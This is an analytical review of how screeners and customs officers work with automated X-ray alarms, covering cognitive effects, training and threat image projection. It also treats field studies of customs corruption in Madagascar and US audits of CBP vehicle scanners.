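Huegli and colleagues offer two explanations. Screeners may stop searching once they have dealt with the alarm, or the red frame may draw their attention and make other objects harder to notice. The groups with miscues spent no longer on images with guns and knives than the other group did, so it seems unlikely that they checked the mark and then searched the whole bag.

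Earlier studies also support an effect of this kind. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used eye-tracking and found that people mainly inspected the marked areas. In a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searching bags for knives missed most of the knives when the alarm was in the wrong place. Radiologists looking for breast cancer also benefited less from software when it marked the wrong spot. These studies may have found larger effects partly because their images were black and white, since colour makes weapons easier to pick out.

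The experiments above tested simulated or older software. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes a test of newer systems that automatically mark knives and guns in cabin bags. CASRA, a Swiss research centre that also took part in ACXIS, used eye-tracking to measure how long airport security officers looked at threats with and without these marks. It was still analysing the data in June 2025. Bielby's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (2026) reports that the airport's operator was installing such software by January 2026.

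### Images without an alarm

Officers might also search less carefully when they see no alarm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Some of the freight goods that officers missed in the ACXIS test were probably in images with a false structure alarm and others in images with no alarm, and the published results do not separate these cases.

The bomb results from Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners keep searching when the software marks nothing. The screeners found 90% of the 64 bombs, but the software marked only 48. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the 16 unmarked ones. But these screeners had trained extensively on bombs and knew that the software missed a quarter of them. A customs officer who has not heard of the software missing anything for months may search less thoroughly.

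Some systems may soon remove this search. The manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced that European certification of its software had cleared the way for "alarm-only screening" at airports, which suggests that screeners would look only at images with an alarm. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) describes a test of a similar arrangement with 18 students at a simulated metro checkpoint. In one mode, the software hid every image it classified as safe.

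When the software was right 90% of the time, the students rated this mode higher than the two that showed them every image. But in a set of 100 bags, 30 of which held a forbidden item, the software would hide an average of three of those 30, and no student could find them. At 70% accuracy it would hide nine, and the students were reluctant to rely on it. The ratings are only a rough indication, because there were just six students at each level of accuracy. The missed items, however, result from the design, because officers cannot correct a miss in an image they never see.

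### Dismissal after many false alarms

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore correct ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports an experiment in which airport screeners used three versions of simulated software that looked for bombs and bare explosives. Bare explosives lack the battery, wires and detonator that make a bomb recognisable, and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. One version of the software was active for only a quarter of the bags.

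| Version of the software | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hit rate | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, but this helps only if they accept the correct ones. With the first version, they ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Searching after every alarm would have caught more of these explosives.

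The screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones. They cleared so many false alarms that they flagged a similar share of harmless bags with all three versions of the software. They found at least 79% of the bombs with every version, even when the software marked only 21%. They had trouble with items they could not confirm by eye.

This is a serious problem for image alarms in cargo. An alarm is most useful when it marks something the officer would not have recognised, but officers are most likely to reject those alarms. If officers also accepted alarms only as often as alarms are right, they would reject nearly all of them at a crossing where 0.6% are right.

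### Experience and trust

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of each group could use software that marked guns and knives. The researchers measured detection with a score that combines hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who guesses scores zero. The software raised the students' average score from 1.15 to 1.49, but the screeners' average barely changed, from 2.29 without it to 2.33 with it.

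The screeners flagged bags more readily when they had the software. The scores and the study's measure of response bias together imply that they flagged about 84% of bags with a weapon instead of 76%, and about 9% of harmless bags instead of 6%. This result follows from the article's own formula and averages, although its discussion describes the opposite shift. At customs, such a shift would mean more finds and more needless inspections, and officers would be no better at telling illicit loads from harmless ones.

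The screeners and students gave the software similar trust ratings, 4.27 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, but the screeners accepted 76% of its alarms and the students 58%. When it gave no alarm, the screeners agreed that the bag was safe 96% of the time and the students 88%. The screeners' trust ratings had almost no correlation with how often they accepted alarms, although this analysis included only 12 screeners.

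A customs service therefore cannot detect over-reliance just by asking officers how much they trust the software. High agreement with the software does not prove over-reliance either. In this experiment the software gave an alarm whenever a bag held a weapon, so screeners who followed it when it gave no alarm were always right. The experiment could not show what they would do if the software missed a weapon.

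### Missed detections when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they work without software. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and researchers have found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues studied it in students who looked for a letter among similar letters (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026).

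In one of their experiments, 32 students searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. Each of these two targets appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The students missed 32% of the targets, and eye-tracking showed that they had never looked at the target in more than half of these misses. When there was no target, they looked at an average of 16 or 17 of the 24 letters before moving on.

Each letter still appeared 50 times as often as contraband did at the crossing in the previous section. When software flags most of the contraband, contraband is even rarer in the images left unmarked. At that crossing, fewer than one in 1,000 vehicles without an alarm carried contraband. An officer reading those images would have very little reason to expect a find, so the low-prevalence effect should be strongest there.

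According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when researchers tried to reduce it by making people wait before answering, showing them half of the display at a time, or telling them which areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search each image reduced the effect in one study but not in another. Telling customs officers to take longer over each image probably would not solve the problem by itself.

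### Training and explanations

Training is the best-supported remedy. In the ACXIS experiment, it raised the hit rates of both Dutch and Swiss staff without raising their false-alarm rates. In a 2020 international study of cargo screening, CASRA randomly assigned more than 100 participants to computer-based training or no training. After about 11 hours of practice, average hits rose by 8% and false alarms fell by 6%. However, CASRA makes the training software, and half of the test images contained a bomb.

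Customs services already use training from the same centre, CASRA, which announced in June 2026 that it had supported a course in Switzerland for customs officers from Cameroon. The experiments suggest that such courses help officers recognise contraband. None of the experiments tested whether training also stops a miscue from misleading officers, a question that Huegli and colleagues left for further research.

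Explaining the software's weaknesses to its users did not improve detection in one experiment. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020), in *Some cues are more equal than others*, had 120 students search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives with the help of software. Half of the students read that the software could mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike. These students took longer to decide and detected weapons no better than the other students.

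In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) studied whether giving 33 professional screeners facts about AI-based detection software improves their understanding of it and their trust in it. Better understanding might help, but the earlier experiments show that neither trust ratings nor explanations reliably indicate what people find.

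More detailed alarms can also worsen performance. Zhou gave students either a simple message of "danger" or "safe", or one of four messages that also showed when the software was less certain. With software that was right 90% of the time, the students' average d′ was 1.87 with the four messages, well below the 2.56 the software would have scored alone. They did better with the simple message. This is a reason to test graded alarms before introducing them, but a comparison of six students is too small to rule them out.

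### Projected test images

Many airports project pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn whether an item was projected as soon as they respond, and the airport can measure each screener's hit rate. Together with covert tests, projection raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle by adding 50 test displays, each with a known target, to 250 ordinary displays. The students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, adding test displays raised the hit rate from 68% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the test displays, but they did not look at more letters.

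The benefit did not carry over to targets missing from the test displays. When students searched for both a T and an O but the test displays contained only one of them, they became no better at finding the other. A customs service that projected only guns into its images could not expect officers to find more cocaine. It would need to vary the contraband and hiding places, and add new ones as smuggling changed.

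Projected images also have to look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to judge 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners' ratings indicated a visible fault or an unlikely scenario in 34% of the images, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags and suitcases.

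Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected items on average. If they recognised some of these items by flaws in the images, the figure overstates how well they would detect real weapons. Airports use such figures to decide who needs more training, so if the images are unrealistic, airports could also overlook the screeners who need it most.

At the crossing with 20 loads of contraband among 10,000 vehicles, customs would have to project items into about 180 images to raise the share of images with contraband to 2%. That seems manageable, and it would provide a regular estimate of how much each officer misses, which most customs services lack. But no one has run a comparable experiment with projected contraband at a working cargo scanner, so the size of the benefit for customs is unknown.

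### A second check for every alarm

Another remedy is to have someone other than the person reading the image decide about the alarm. In most countries that use automatic explosives detection for cabin bags, a bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to another screener, who tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. CASRA recommends sending every flagged bag to a second check when fewer than half of the alarms are correct. Huegli and colleagues recommend this too, and say the first screener should still search the image for other threats.

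This would prevent screeners from dismissing correct alarms. It could also limit the harm from miscues, because someone who opens a bag to look for explosives may come across the knife. But Huegli and colleagues did not compare this procedure with the usual one. They based their recommendation on the errors screeners made when resolving alarms on screen, and on computer simulations in which airports could check about 5% of bags a second time without more staff.

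Cargo is much harder to check again. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, software at the crossing in the previous section would flag about 500 of the 10,000 vehicles, twice as many as officers could open. A second check on every flagged vehicle would have to be quicker than unloading, such as a dog search, a density meter reading or a review of the image by another officer. The experiments do not show how much contraband those quicker checks would miss.

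### Reading the image before seeing the alarm

If an alarm distracts officers from the rest of the image, they could record their own judgment before seeing the alarm. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) gives some idea of the possible benefit. Researchers from an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a Beijing company used 33,819 airport checkpoint images that more than 100 inspectors had judged without the software's alarms. They then ran a detection model on the same images, and an expert reviewed the results.

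The inspectors found 90.3% of the prohibited items and the software found 96.1%. The software wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless bags, compared with 5% for the inspectors. The software alone flagged 840 images that contained a prohibited item, and the inspectors alone flagged 339.

Opening every bag that either the inspectors or the software flagged would therefore produce 840 more finds than the inspectors made alone, but it would require 5,313 extra openings, or about six for each extra find. Most of these finds were items such as power banks, cosmetics, liquids and lighters. Knives, tools, alcohol and other rare items made up only 1.6% of what the inspectors flagged, and the software was worse than the inspectors at finding them.

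The study gives a hit rate of 100% for the combined method because the researchers treated every bag that both the inspector and the software had cleared as harmless. Even if the two made mistakes independently, the other figures suggest that about 38 items got past both.

The figures also come from combining decisions afterwards, so no inspector had to decide whether to change an earlier answer after seeing an alarm. Some might stick to their first judgment, and others might defer to the software every time. Having officers read the image first is promising for customs because it preserves an independent judgment, but it needs to be tested in an experiment where officers make both decisions.

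### How far the results apply to customs

Airport screeners have seconds to search a small bag for a short list of weapons and bombs, while customs officers have a few minutes to search a whole vehicle or container and must compare the image with the papers. The effects of attention and rare targets probably apply to both jobs, since they also appear in radiologists and students, but the size of each effect could be very different.

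The most important difference from real border work is how often targets appear. Huegli and colleagues put prohibited items in 24% of their images, the ACXIS test had illicit goods in 25%, and Chavaillaz and colleagues' 2019 experiment had targets in 50%. Experiments need many targets to produce reliable statistics, but this also makes alarms correct far more often than at a border. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm in real work, where targets are rarer. The experiments may therefore make image alarms look more useful than they would be in practice.

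The results are also not fully independent. Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of the miscue study, both experiments by Chavaillaz and colleagues, and the study of projected images. CASRA also built the simulator for the ACXIS test. The work by Becker and colleagues and Zhou comes from elsewhere, but it used students and did not repeat the same tests. No separate group has yet repeated the ACXIS finding about the structure alarm with customs officers and working software.

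Finally, nothing is at stake in a simulator, so the experiments leave out the pressures that push real officers towards release or inspection. They also leave out bribery, which field studies in Madagascar suggest may give customs inspectors a reason to ignore a correct alarm.

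## Field studies of customs inspectors in Madagascar

Two studies used customs records to track how inspectors at Madagascar's seaports responded to warnings about particular declarations. These inspectors decide on real shipments, and some can earn far more by ignoring fraud than by finding it. The laboratory experiments were largely about people who followed an alarm too closely or overlooked the rest of the image. In Madagascar, the main problem was that inspectors often made little use of the detailed advice they had.

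### Inspectors' pay and the advice they received

Customs collects almost half of Madagascar's tax revenue. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, a working paper by Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), covers the main port, Toamasina, and seven smaller seaports. Inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, roughly 21 times the country's annual output per person, plus 5% to 20% of the fines they issued. A very senior civil servant told the researchers that some inspectors received more than $200,000 a year in informal payments.

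In a national survey of inspectors, only 23% said their colleagues acted with integrity, and 6% said customs punished unethical behaviour. Almost a third reported regular threats from traders. The results may not hold in countries where bribery is rarer, because inspectors who face a real risk of dismissal might respond differently to advice.

About two-thirds of the recorded fraud was undervaluation, in which the importer declares a price below the real one to pay less duty. An inspector cannot tell what the importer paid by opening the container, and under World Trade Organization rules customs should accept the invoice value by default. An inspector who suspects a false price therefore needs outside information to justify changing it.

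Some of that information came from GasyNet, a public-private partnership and subsidiary of the Swiss inspection group SGS. GasyNet used a risk model to score every declaration from 1 to 9. For about 5% of declarations, its specialists abroad also wrote a report on the goods' true value, using market prices, similar shipments and contacts in exporting countries. People wrote this valuation advice, so the study does not directly test how inspectors respond to advice from software.

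### The effect of valuation advice

Inspectors recorded fraud in 45% of the declarations with valuation advice and 3% of those without it. Much of this gap arose because GasyNet gave advice on the declarations that already looked most suspicious.

To separate the two, Chalendard and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes who receives advice but should not otherwise affect the outcome. Their instrument was the share of declarations that received advice among those with the same risk score, port and month. This share varied over time and between ports.

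Suppose GasyNet advised on 10% of the declarations with a score of 8 at one port in March and 20% in April, and inspectors recorded fraud in 5% of the whole group in March and 7% in April. If nothing else relevant changed, the effect of advice is

effect = change in fraud rate ÷ change in share with advice = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20

or 20 percentage points for each declaration that received advice. The actual analysis also adjusted for the importer, inspector, type of goods and country of origin, and for anything that affected the whole port in a given month.

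By this method, advice raised the chance that an inspector recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 37 points). It raised the tax collected by 5.2 percentage points. Inspectors also scanned more of the goods and took about twice as long to assess the declarations.

The extra tax came to about $441 for an average declaration and a report cost about $250, so the advice seems to have raised more than it cost. But the importers who received this scrutiny had declared values averaging 37% below GasyNet's, and inspectors corrected only a small part of that gap. When managers at Toamasina assessed inspectors' performance, they counted the share of advised declarations marked as fraudulent. An inspector could therefore satisfy them by recording fraud and adding a little tax.

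### Testing the instrument

The estimate is sound only if the share of declarations with advice affects inspectors' decisions through the advice alone. That would not hold if, for example, inspectors were busier when more declarations came with advice, or if importers noticed the extra scrutiny and declared more honestly. When Chalendard and colleagues adjusted for each inspector's workload and, separately, for how far the declared price was below other importers' prices, the estimate for fraud barely changed.

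They also checked whether inspectors neglected their other declarations when more of their work came with advice, and found no sign of it. The paper's introduction presents this as a test of the instrument, but the supporting table uses each inspector's own share of advised declarations. The instrument is the share for a port, month and risk score, so the check does not test it directly.

A local surge in fraud is harder to rule out. If GasyNet's staff heard that traders at one port had begun to falsify invoices for a certain kind of shipment, they might write more reports on those shipments in the same month that inspectors found more fraud in them. The estimated effect of the advice would then include some of the effect of the surge. Adjusting for other importers' prices helps only partly, because those importers may be undervaluing their goods too.

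### Weaker responses when more tax was at stake

Inspectors followed GasyNet's valuation advice less closely when more tax was at stake, although honest inspectors would presumably take the most care over those declarations. Chalendard and colleagues called a declaration high-stakes if the tax due on GasyNet's valuation exceeded $10,000. When importers had declared half of the advised value, following the advice fully would have meant adding the other 50%. Inspectors added about 22% of the advised value to low-stakes declarations but only about 10% to high-stakes ones.

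Suppose GasyNet values one shipment at $20,000 and another at $100,000, and both importers declare half the value. On this pattern, the inspector adds $4,400 to the first declaration and $10,000 to the second. The average tax rate for declarations with advice is 37%, so at that rate the treasury still loses about $2,100 on the first shipment and $14,800 on the second. The second loss is more than an inspector's annual salary, so the importer could offer a large bribe and still save money.

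The weaker response appears only among heavily undervalued goods. When the declared value was close to GasyNet's, inspectors recorded fraud more often in high-stakes declarations than in low-stakes ones. The study's estimates imply that this pattern reversed once undervaluation reached about 30%. At 50%, inspectors were about 7 percentage points less likely to record fraud when the stakes were high.

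Bribery is a plausible explanation, but this evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the average effect of advice. Testing several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, so the researchers corrected for this with q-values, which estimate the share of false positives among results at least as strong. The q-value was 0.05 for the change in declared value, 0.14 for fraud and 0.20 for tax. Large importers may also be better at threatening inspectors or contesting decisions, and either could produce the same pattern without a bribe.

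Errors in the advice could also contribute. The researchers calculated both the undervaluation and the tax at stake from GasyNet's figure. If that figure was much too high, an honest declaration would look heavily undervalued and high-stakes, and a fair inspector would be right to change it only slightly. Chalendard and colleagues doubted that such errors could explain the whole gap between the advice and inspectors' corrections. But in a sample of about 100 declarations, GasyNet's prices correlated at only 0.30 to 0.41 with prices from three other sources.

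### A randomised trial of detailed comments

From October 2018 to February 2019, the researchers ran a trial with the customs service's own risk management unit. The unit was supposed to send inspectors comments on suspicious declarations, but its comments were usually missing or copied from GasyNet. In the trial, GasyNet's system picked 24 high-risk declarations at random each working day, and the unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. Staff were asked to suggest a price, cite similar past shipments and tell the inspector what to check.

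The main comparison was between 992 declarations that the system had picked for detailed comments and 4,733 that it had not. None of them had valuation advice, and all had a risk score of 8 or 9. Inspectors in both groups therefore knew that the risk model had rated the goods as suspicious, so the trial measured the added effect of a fuller explanation.

| Outcome | Average without detailed comments | Change with detailed comments |
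|---|---|---|
| Inspector scanned the goods | 20.9% | +10.6 points |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 3.2% | +3.1 points |
| Increase in tax after assessment | 0.7% | +1.0 point |

Detailed comments roughly doubled the rate of recorded fraud. They added little cost because the unit reorganised its existing work without hiring anyone, but they lengthened assessment by more than a quarter. The comments produced no clear improvement among declarations that already had valuation advice, though only 123 of those declarations received comments, too few to detect a modest effect.

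Comments that gave a price, a weight or a past transaction raised recorded fraud by 4.7 points and tax by 1.3 points. Vaguer comments led inspectors to scan almost as many extra shipments but had no measurable effect on recorded fraud or tax. They seem to have delayed traders and used customs effort without any benefit.

However, specific comments were not randomly assigned, and analysts may have found it easier to cite a price when the fraud was obvious. The researchers tried to correct for this using differences between the unit's three teams, and reported similar results.

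Inspectors again made smaller corrections to heavily undervalued declarations when more tax was at stake. But this part of the trial had only about 500 declarations, and the result was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, so it offers little independent support for the earlier finding.

Software could retrieve prices and past transactions for every declaration far more cheaply than analysts can, but inspectors might respond differently to it. An inspector who receives a comment from the risk unit knows that a colleague has looked at the case and might notice if nothing happens. An automatic message might not create that pressure unless somebody reviews the responses. A trial of software would need to vary both the explanation inspectors receive and whether anyone reviews their responses, to separate the two effects.

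### Tags announcing a later check

The researchers tried to measure the effect of that pressure alone. They randomly chose another group of high-risk declarations and attached a message saying that customs would later evaluate how the inspector had handled them. The message contained no information about the goods.

Among declarations without valuation advice, 196 carried the tag. Inspectors scanned these 9.5 percentage points more often, but recorded almost no additional fraud and collected almost no additional tax. Auditors can easily verify a scan, so inspectors may have done that visible part of the job without challenging the declared value.

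Even the increase in scanning is uncertain. Its q-value was 0.42, and the tagged group was riskier from the start, with 46% of its declarations beginning in the red channel compared with 29% of the others. Because the group was small, the true effect on recorded fraud could have been as large as the effect of detailed comments.

The threat of punishment was also weak. Customs announced no penalties, and the trial ran after a series of strikes and during a presidential election, when inspectors may have expected their senior managers to lose their posts. The result gives no reason to expect much from monitoring without consequences, but it does not show that a credible threat would fail.

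### How brokers obtained the inspectors they wanted

A good warning is of little use if the trader can choose which inspector reads it. In Toamasina, brokers file declarations for importers, and the computer is supposed to assign each new declaration to the available inspector with the fewest cases waiting. Belgian officers interviewed for research covered two sections later say that splitting duties deters bribery. Random assignment has a similar purpose, because a broker who doesn't know which inspector will handle a declaration can't arrange a bribe in advance.

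Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether the computer followed this rule. If it did, an inspector who handles 6% of the port's declarations should also handle about 6% of each broker's. The study measures the departure from the rule as

excess share = actual share of the broker's declarations − expected share

An average broker filed 173 declarations in six months, so the inspector in this example should receive about ten of them. If the inspector received 40, the actual share would be 23% and the excess share 17 percentage points. Some differences from the expected share happen by chance, so the researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and counted a pairing as suspicious only if it occurred far more often than was plausible in the simulations.

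Between January 2015 and November 2017, about 10% of declarations belonged to suspicious pairings. These declarations had higher risk scores and tax rates than others, and GasyNet was more likely to have issued valuation advice on them. Although they were often flagged as risky, they went to inspectors who treated them leniently. For every ten-point rise in the excess share, inspectors cleared goods about 20% faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, after adjustment for the risk of the goods.

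The researchers did not observe any bribes, and their method does not need the kind of confessions or payment records that support the prosecutions described in a later section. Their evidence is the combination of unlikely pairings of brokers and inspectors, risky goods and lenient treatment. They found that neither workload nor familiarity between broker and inspector explained the results. Suspicious pairings were also almost absent among goods exempt from tax or inspection, where a broker would gain little from choosing the inspector.

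Most of the manipulation apparently came from the customs IT department. The port manager could reassign declarations by hand but did so in only 6% of cases. An outside auditor noticed that staff used the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally used for a few major changes a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT.

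The scheme cost about 3% of the taxes collected, according to the published version of the study (2023). The 2021 working paper estimates that declarations in suspicious pairings would have yielded 26% more tax without the scheme. Both estimates are rough because they depend on what the goods should have cost, and they exclude bribes paid to inspectors whom the computer had chosen properly.

This scheme may also help explain the weak response to valuation advice on high-stakes declarations, since some of the inspectors who ignored GasyNet's advice may have received those declarations because they were expected to ignore it. The two studies cover overlapping periods, and about half the declarations in suspicious pairings had a potential tax yield above $20,000, compared with a quarter of the rest.

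### Manipulation after GasyNet took over assignment

When the researchers presented their early findings, the head of customs sanctioned several inspectors, suspended the head of IT and gave GasyNet the job of assigning declarations. The new system started on 18 November 2017, and suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Tax revenue per declaration rose at first.

After about four months, the pairings returned. GasyNet's software could assign a declaration only if it received an automatic notice of it, and customs IT staff had found a way to switch that notice off. In the year after the change, they kept 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%, out of GasyNet's system.

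Not all of the withheld declarations were part of a corrupt deal, because switching off the notice affected every declaration that arrived while it was off. But they had higher risk scores and tax rates, and they tended to go to inspectors who had dealt unusually often with the same brokers before the reform. When GasyNet did assign the inspector, there were hardly any suspicious pairings. The random assignment worked, but the connection that supplied it with cases was vulnerable.

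GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing its own daily list with the list of goods that customs had cleared. Any customs service could apply this simple check to selection software. If customs clears a declaration that has no risk score or assignment record, somebody should have to explain why. VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs* (2022), an interview with two of the researchers, also stresses that measures against manipulation need careful monitoring. Improved IT infrastructure eventually helped end the practice in Toamasina.

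### Fraud records written by inspectors

Both studies measured fraud largely by what inspectors chose to record, so a rise in recorded fraud could mean that inspectors detected more, concealed less or accused honest traders to extract a payment. Traders interviewed before and after the trial made a few complaints about inspectors using it to demand extra bribes, but the researchers saw no widespread increase.

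Comparisons of trade records avoid this dependence on inspectors. Chalendard's *Using internal and external sources of information to reduce customs evasion* reports smaller discrepancies in trade statistics where an outside company inspected goods before shipment. This supports the idea that outside information improves enforcement, but the finding concerns inspections abroad, not advice to an officer at the port.

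Unreliable records also distort the fraud frequencies used in risk scores. Suppose an importer files 50 declarations, 10 of them fraudulent, and a bribed inspector records 8 of the 10 as lawful. The importer's fraud frequency is then 0.04 instead of 0.20, which makes one of the port's worst importers look fairly safe.

Managers can draw the wrong conclusion from the same records. In Toamasina, the inspector responsible for the largest losses in a typical half-year cost the treasury an estimated $677,000 but collected $6.5 million, compared with an average of $4.8 million. Inspectors with more suspicious pairings collected more tax per declaration because brokers steered valuable shipments to them. They collected less than their colleagues only in the researchers' separate analysis of high-value shipments.

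## Audits and official reports on systems in use

Madagascar's inspectors wrote the records that their managers used to judge them. Auditors depend less on such records because they work outside the customs service, can demand its internal data and can visit the ports. Audits mostly check whether a service has installed, staffed and measured its equipment as planned, and seldom test how much contraband gets past the equipment. Customs services publish their own accounts of new systems, which usually give more detail about what the systems catch than about what they miss.

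### Vehicle scanning at the US land border

GAO spent a year and a half on its 2025 audit of vehicle scanners. Its staff analysed CBP's performance data and installation plans, and watched officers at crossings under all four field offices that then had scanners ahead of the booth. They examined how CBP used and assessed the scanners and how far installation had progressed, but not how often officers or software misread images.

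CBP began putting scanners ahead of the inspection booth in 2020. Until then, it had mostly used large scanners on vehicles that an officer had referred to secondary inspection. The table shows what changed at the southwest border and CBP's counts of what the new portals led to.

| | Passenger vehicles | Commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Share scanned, fiscal year 2020 | 2% | 16% |
| Share scanned, fiscal year 2024 | 8% | 27% |
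| Referrals after a portal scan, fiscal year 2024 | almost 28,000 | over 15,000 |
| Seizures involving a portal, May 2024 to May 2025 | 48 | 34 |
| Drugs in those seizures | over 1,100 kg | over 9,400 kg |

These counts work out to about 580 referrals for each seizure from a passenger vehicle and 440 for each seizure from a lorry. The ratios are rough because the two periods overlap by only five months. A referral can also take less work than a full search, since it can end with a dog walking round the car. GAO describes officers reading the images and deciding on the referrals, so the figures mainly measure how officers read images. If CBP adds image alarms, it can use these figures as a baseline to check whether officers need fewer referrals for each seizure.

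In *Testimony of Diane J. Sabatino* (2026), the acting head of CBP's field operations told Congress that the agency aimed to scan 40% of passenger vehicles and 70% of commercial vehicles at the southwest border by the end of September 2026. In June, US Senator Hassan (2026) wrote to CBP to ask what shares of vehicles it was scanning. The latest figure she could cite was about 9% of passenger vehicles, from February 2025, and she said that CBP had not answered her earlier questions.

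### More images for each officer

According to a CBP plan that GAO cites, over 90% of drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2% of passenger traffic in secondary inspection. Officers reading those images knew that a colleague had already found something suspicious. Moving the scanner ahead of the booth changes the job, because officers reading portal images see almost everyone who drives up.

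The published figures suggest that officers reading portal images rarely find contraband. About 76 million passenger vehicles crossed the southwest border in fiscal year 2024. If the rise from 2% to 8% came entirely from the portals, they scanned about 4.6 million of these vehicles, and the 48 seizures amount to one for every 95,000 images. An officer who read one image a minute would go roughly 200 eight-hour shifts between seizures. Some contraband surely got through, so more images contained it than the seizures show, but an officer who misses a load doesn't normally find out. The low-prevalence effect probably makes such misses more likely.

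The volume of scans is also growing. Sabatino reported over 17 million scans of vehicles, sea containers and rail cars by large scanners in fiscal year 2025, or about 47,000 a day. At one minute per scan, reading them would take nearly 100 eight-hour shifts a day. Scanning 40% of passenger vehicles at the southwest border would alone produce about 30 million images a year.

Without more staff, CBP can leave scanners idle, spend less time on each image, or have software decide which images officers study. GAO saw idle scanners at one port, where officers said they had not received the extra staff they needed to read the images. CBP was also considering regional centres where officers would read images from several ports. This would help when one crossing is busy and another is quiet, but the officers reading the images would be further from the booth officer, who has spoken to the driver.

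CBP's scanning plan presents new technology as a way to scan everything without hiring large numbers of officers, and Sabatino said that AI would "reduce manual image analysis". Officers might still see every image, or they might see only those that the software flags, as in alarm-only screening at airports. CBP could describe either arrangement as having an officer in the loop, but officers who see only flagged images would have no chance to catch what the software misses.

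### Performance measures without definitions

In 2015, CBP set three requirements for its scanning systems. The scanners should be available 95% of the time. Officers should inspect 100% of the commercial vehicles and containers designated as high-risk, and "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and international mail.

CBP reports results only for availability, which averaged 90% in fiscal year 2024. That year, 51% of individual scanners met the target. Officials told GAO that they did not know how to measure the other two requirements, which were set before they joined the programme. They had no clear definition of "high-risk" and could not say what maintaining 100% inspection meant.

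A definition would help only if CBP kept it stable. Suppose the targeting software gives 1,000 lorries a score above 60 and officers inspect 800 of them, a rate of 80%. If managers then raise the threshold until only 700 lorries qualify, officers can inspect all 700 and report a rate of 100%, even though they are inspecting 100 fewer lorries. Even with a fixed threshold, a rate of 100% would not show how much contraband was in the lorries with low scores.

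A 2019 GAO report gives results for a similar CBP measure, the share of potentially high-risk inbound cargo that the agency "assessed or scanned" before departure or arrival. The phrase covers two different checks, since an officer may be able to assess a shipment without looking inside it.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, agreed with GAO's recommendation to define the measures and report on them. According to Benedict, CBP said it would write performance indicators and reporting requirements for the scanners into new contracts. Contracts are a sensible way to hold suppliers accountable for machines that break down, but they are less suited to measuring what happens when an officer dismisses a correct alarm, which is partly CBP's own responsibility. CBP would need separate measures of how officers and the software perform together.

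### Stated aims and measured results

At the end of April 2026, CBP asked companies for information about AI for its vehicle scanners. MeriTalk reported that the agency wanted to scan more vehicles, shorten the average examination, improve security and reduce officers' workload. The software might outline suspicious areas, assign risk scores, compare the image with the manifest, and recognise altered vehicles or contraband such as drugs and weapons.

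Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) reports that CBP asked for performance metrics and wanted components that fit its own data platforms. Owning the platform could make later audits easier, because CBP could run competing algorithms on the same images and store officers' decisions with the results.

Suppliers' figures will be hard to compare without a common test. A product with a 90% hit rate on clear images of uniform cargo may be weaker than one with a 75% hit rate on mixed loads. Baggage screening has the same problem. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), from the EU Global Threats programme, describes an independent study that found a need for clearer performance and testing standards.

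The results CBP has presented to Congress are for scanners as a whole. Sabatino said the scanners were clearly effective, citing 110,000 pounds of narcotics, about $2.2 million in undeclared currency and 66 hidden passengers found in fiscal year 2025. Those finds came from many kinds of scanners and the officers who used them, so they do not show what image-analysis software contributed. Her testimony included no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the software.

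CBP may have better evidence that it keeps private. According to GAO, in addition to the three contracts for algorithms in 2023, it awarded a fourth for an independent review of systems and design. Some secrecy is justified, because smugglers could exploit knowledge of which loads the software reads badly. But CBP could publish overall error rates without listing specific weaknesses, or give the details to auditors in confidence. By May 2026, an official had described AI models as part of the agency's cargo scanning, but the public still had little basis for judging them.

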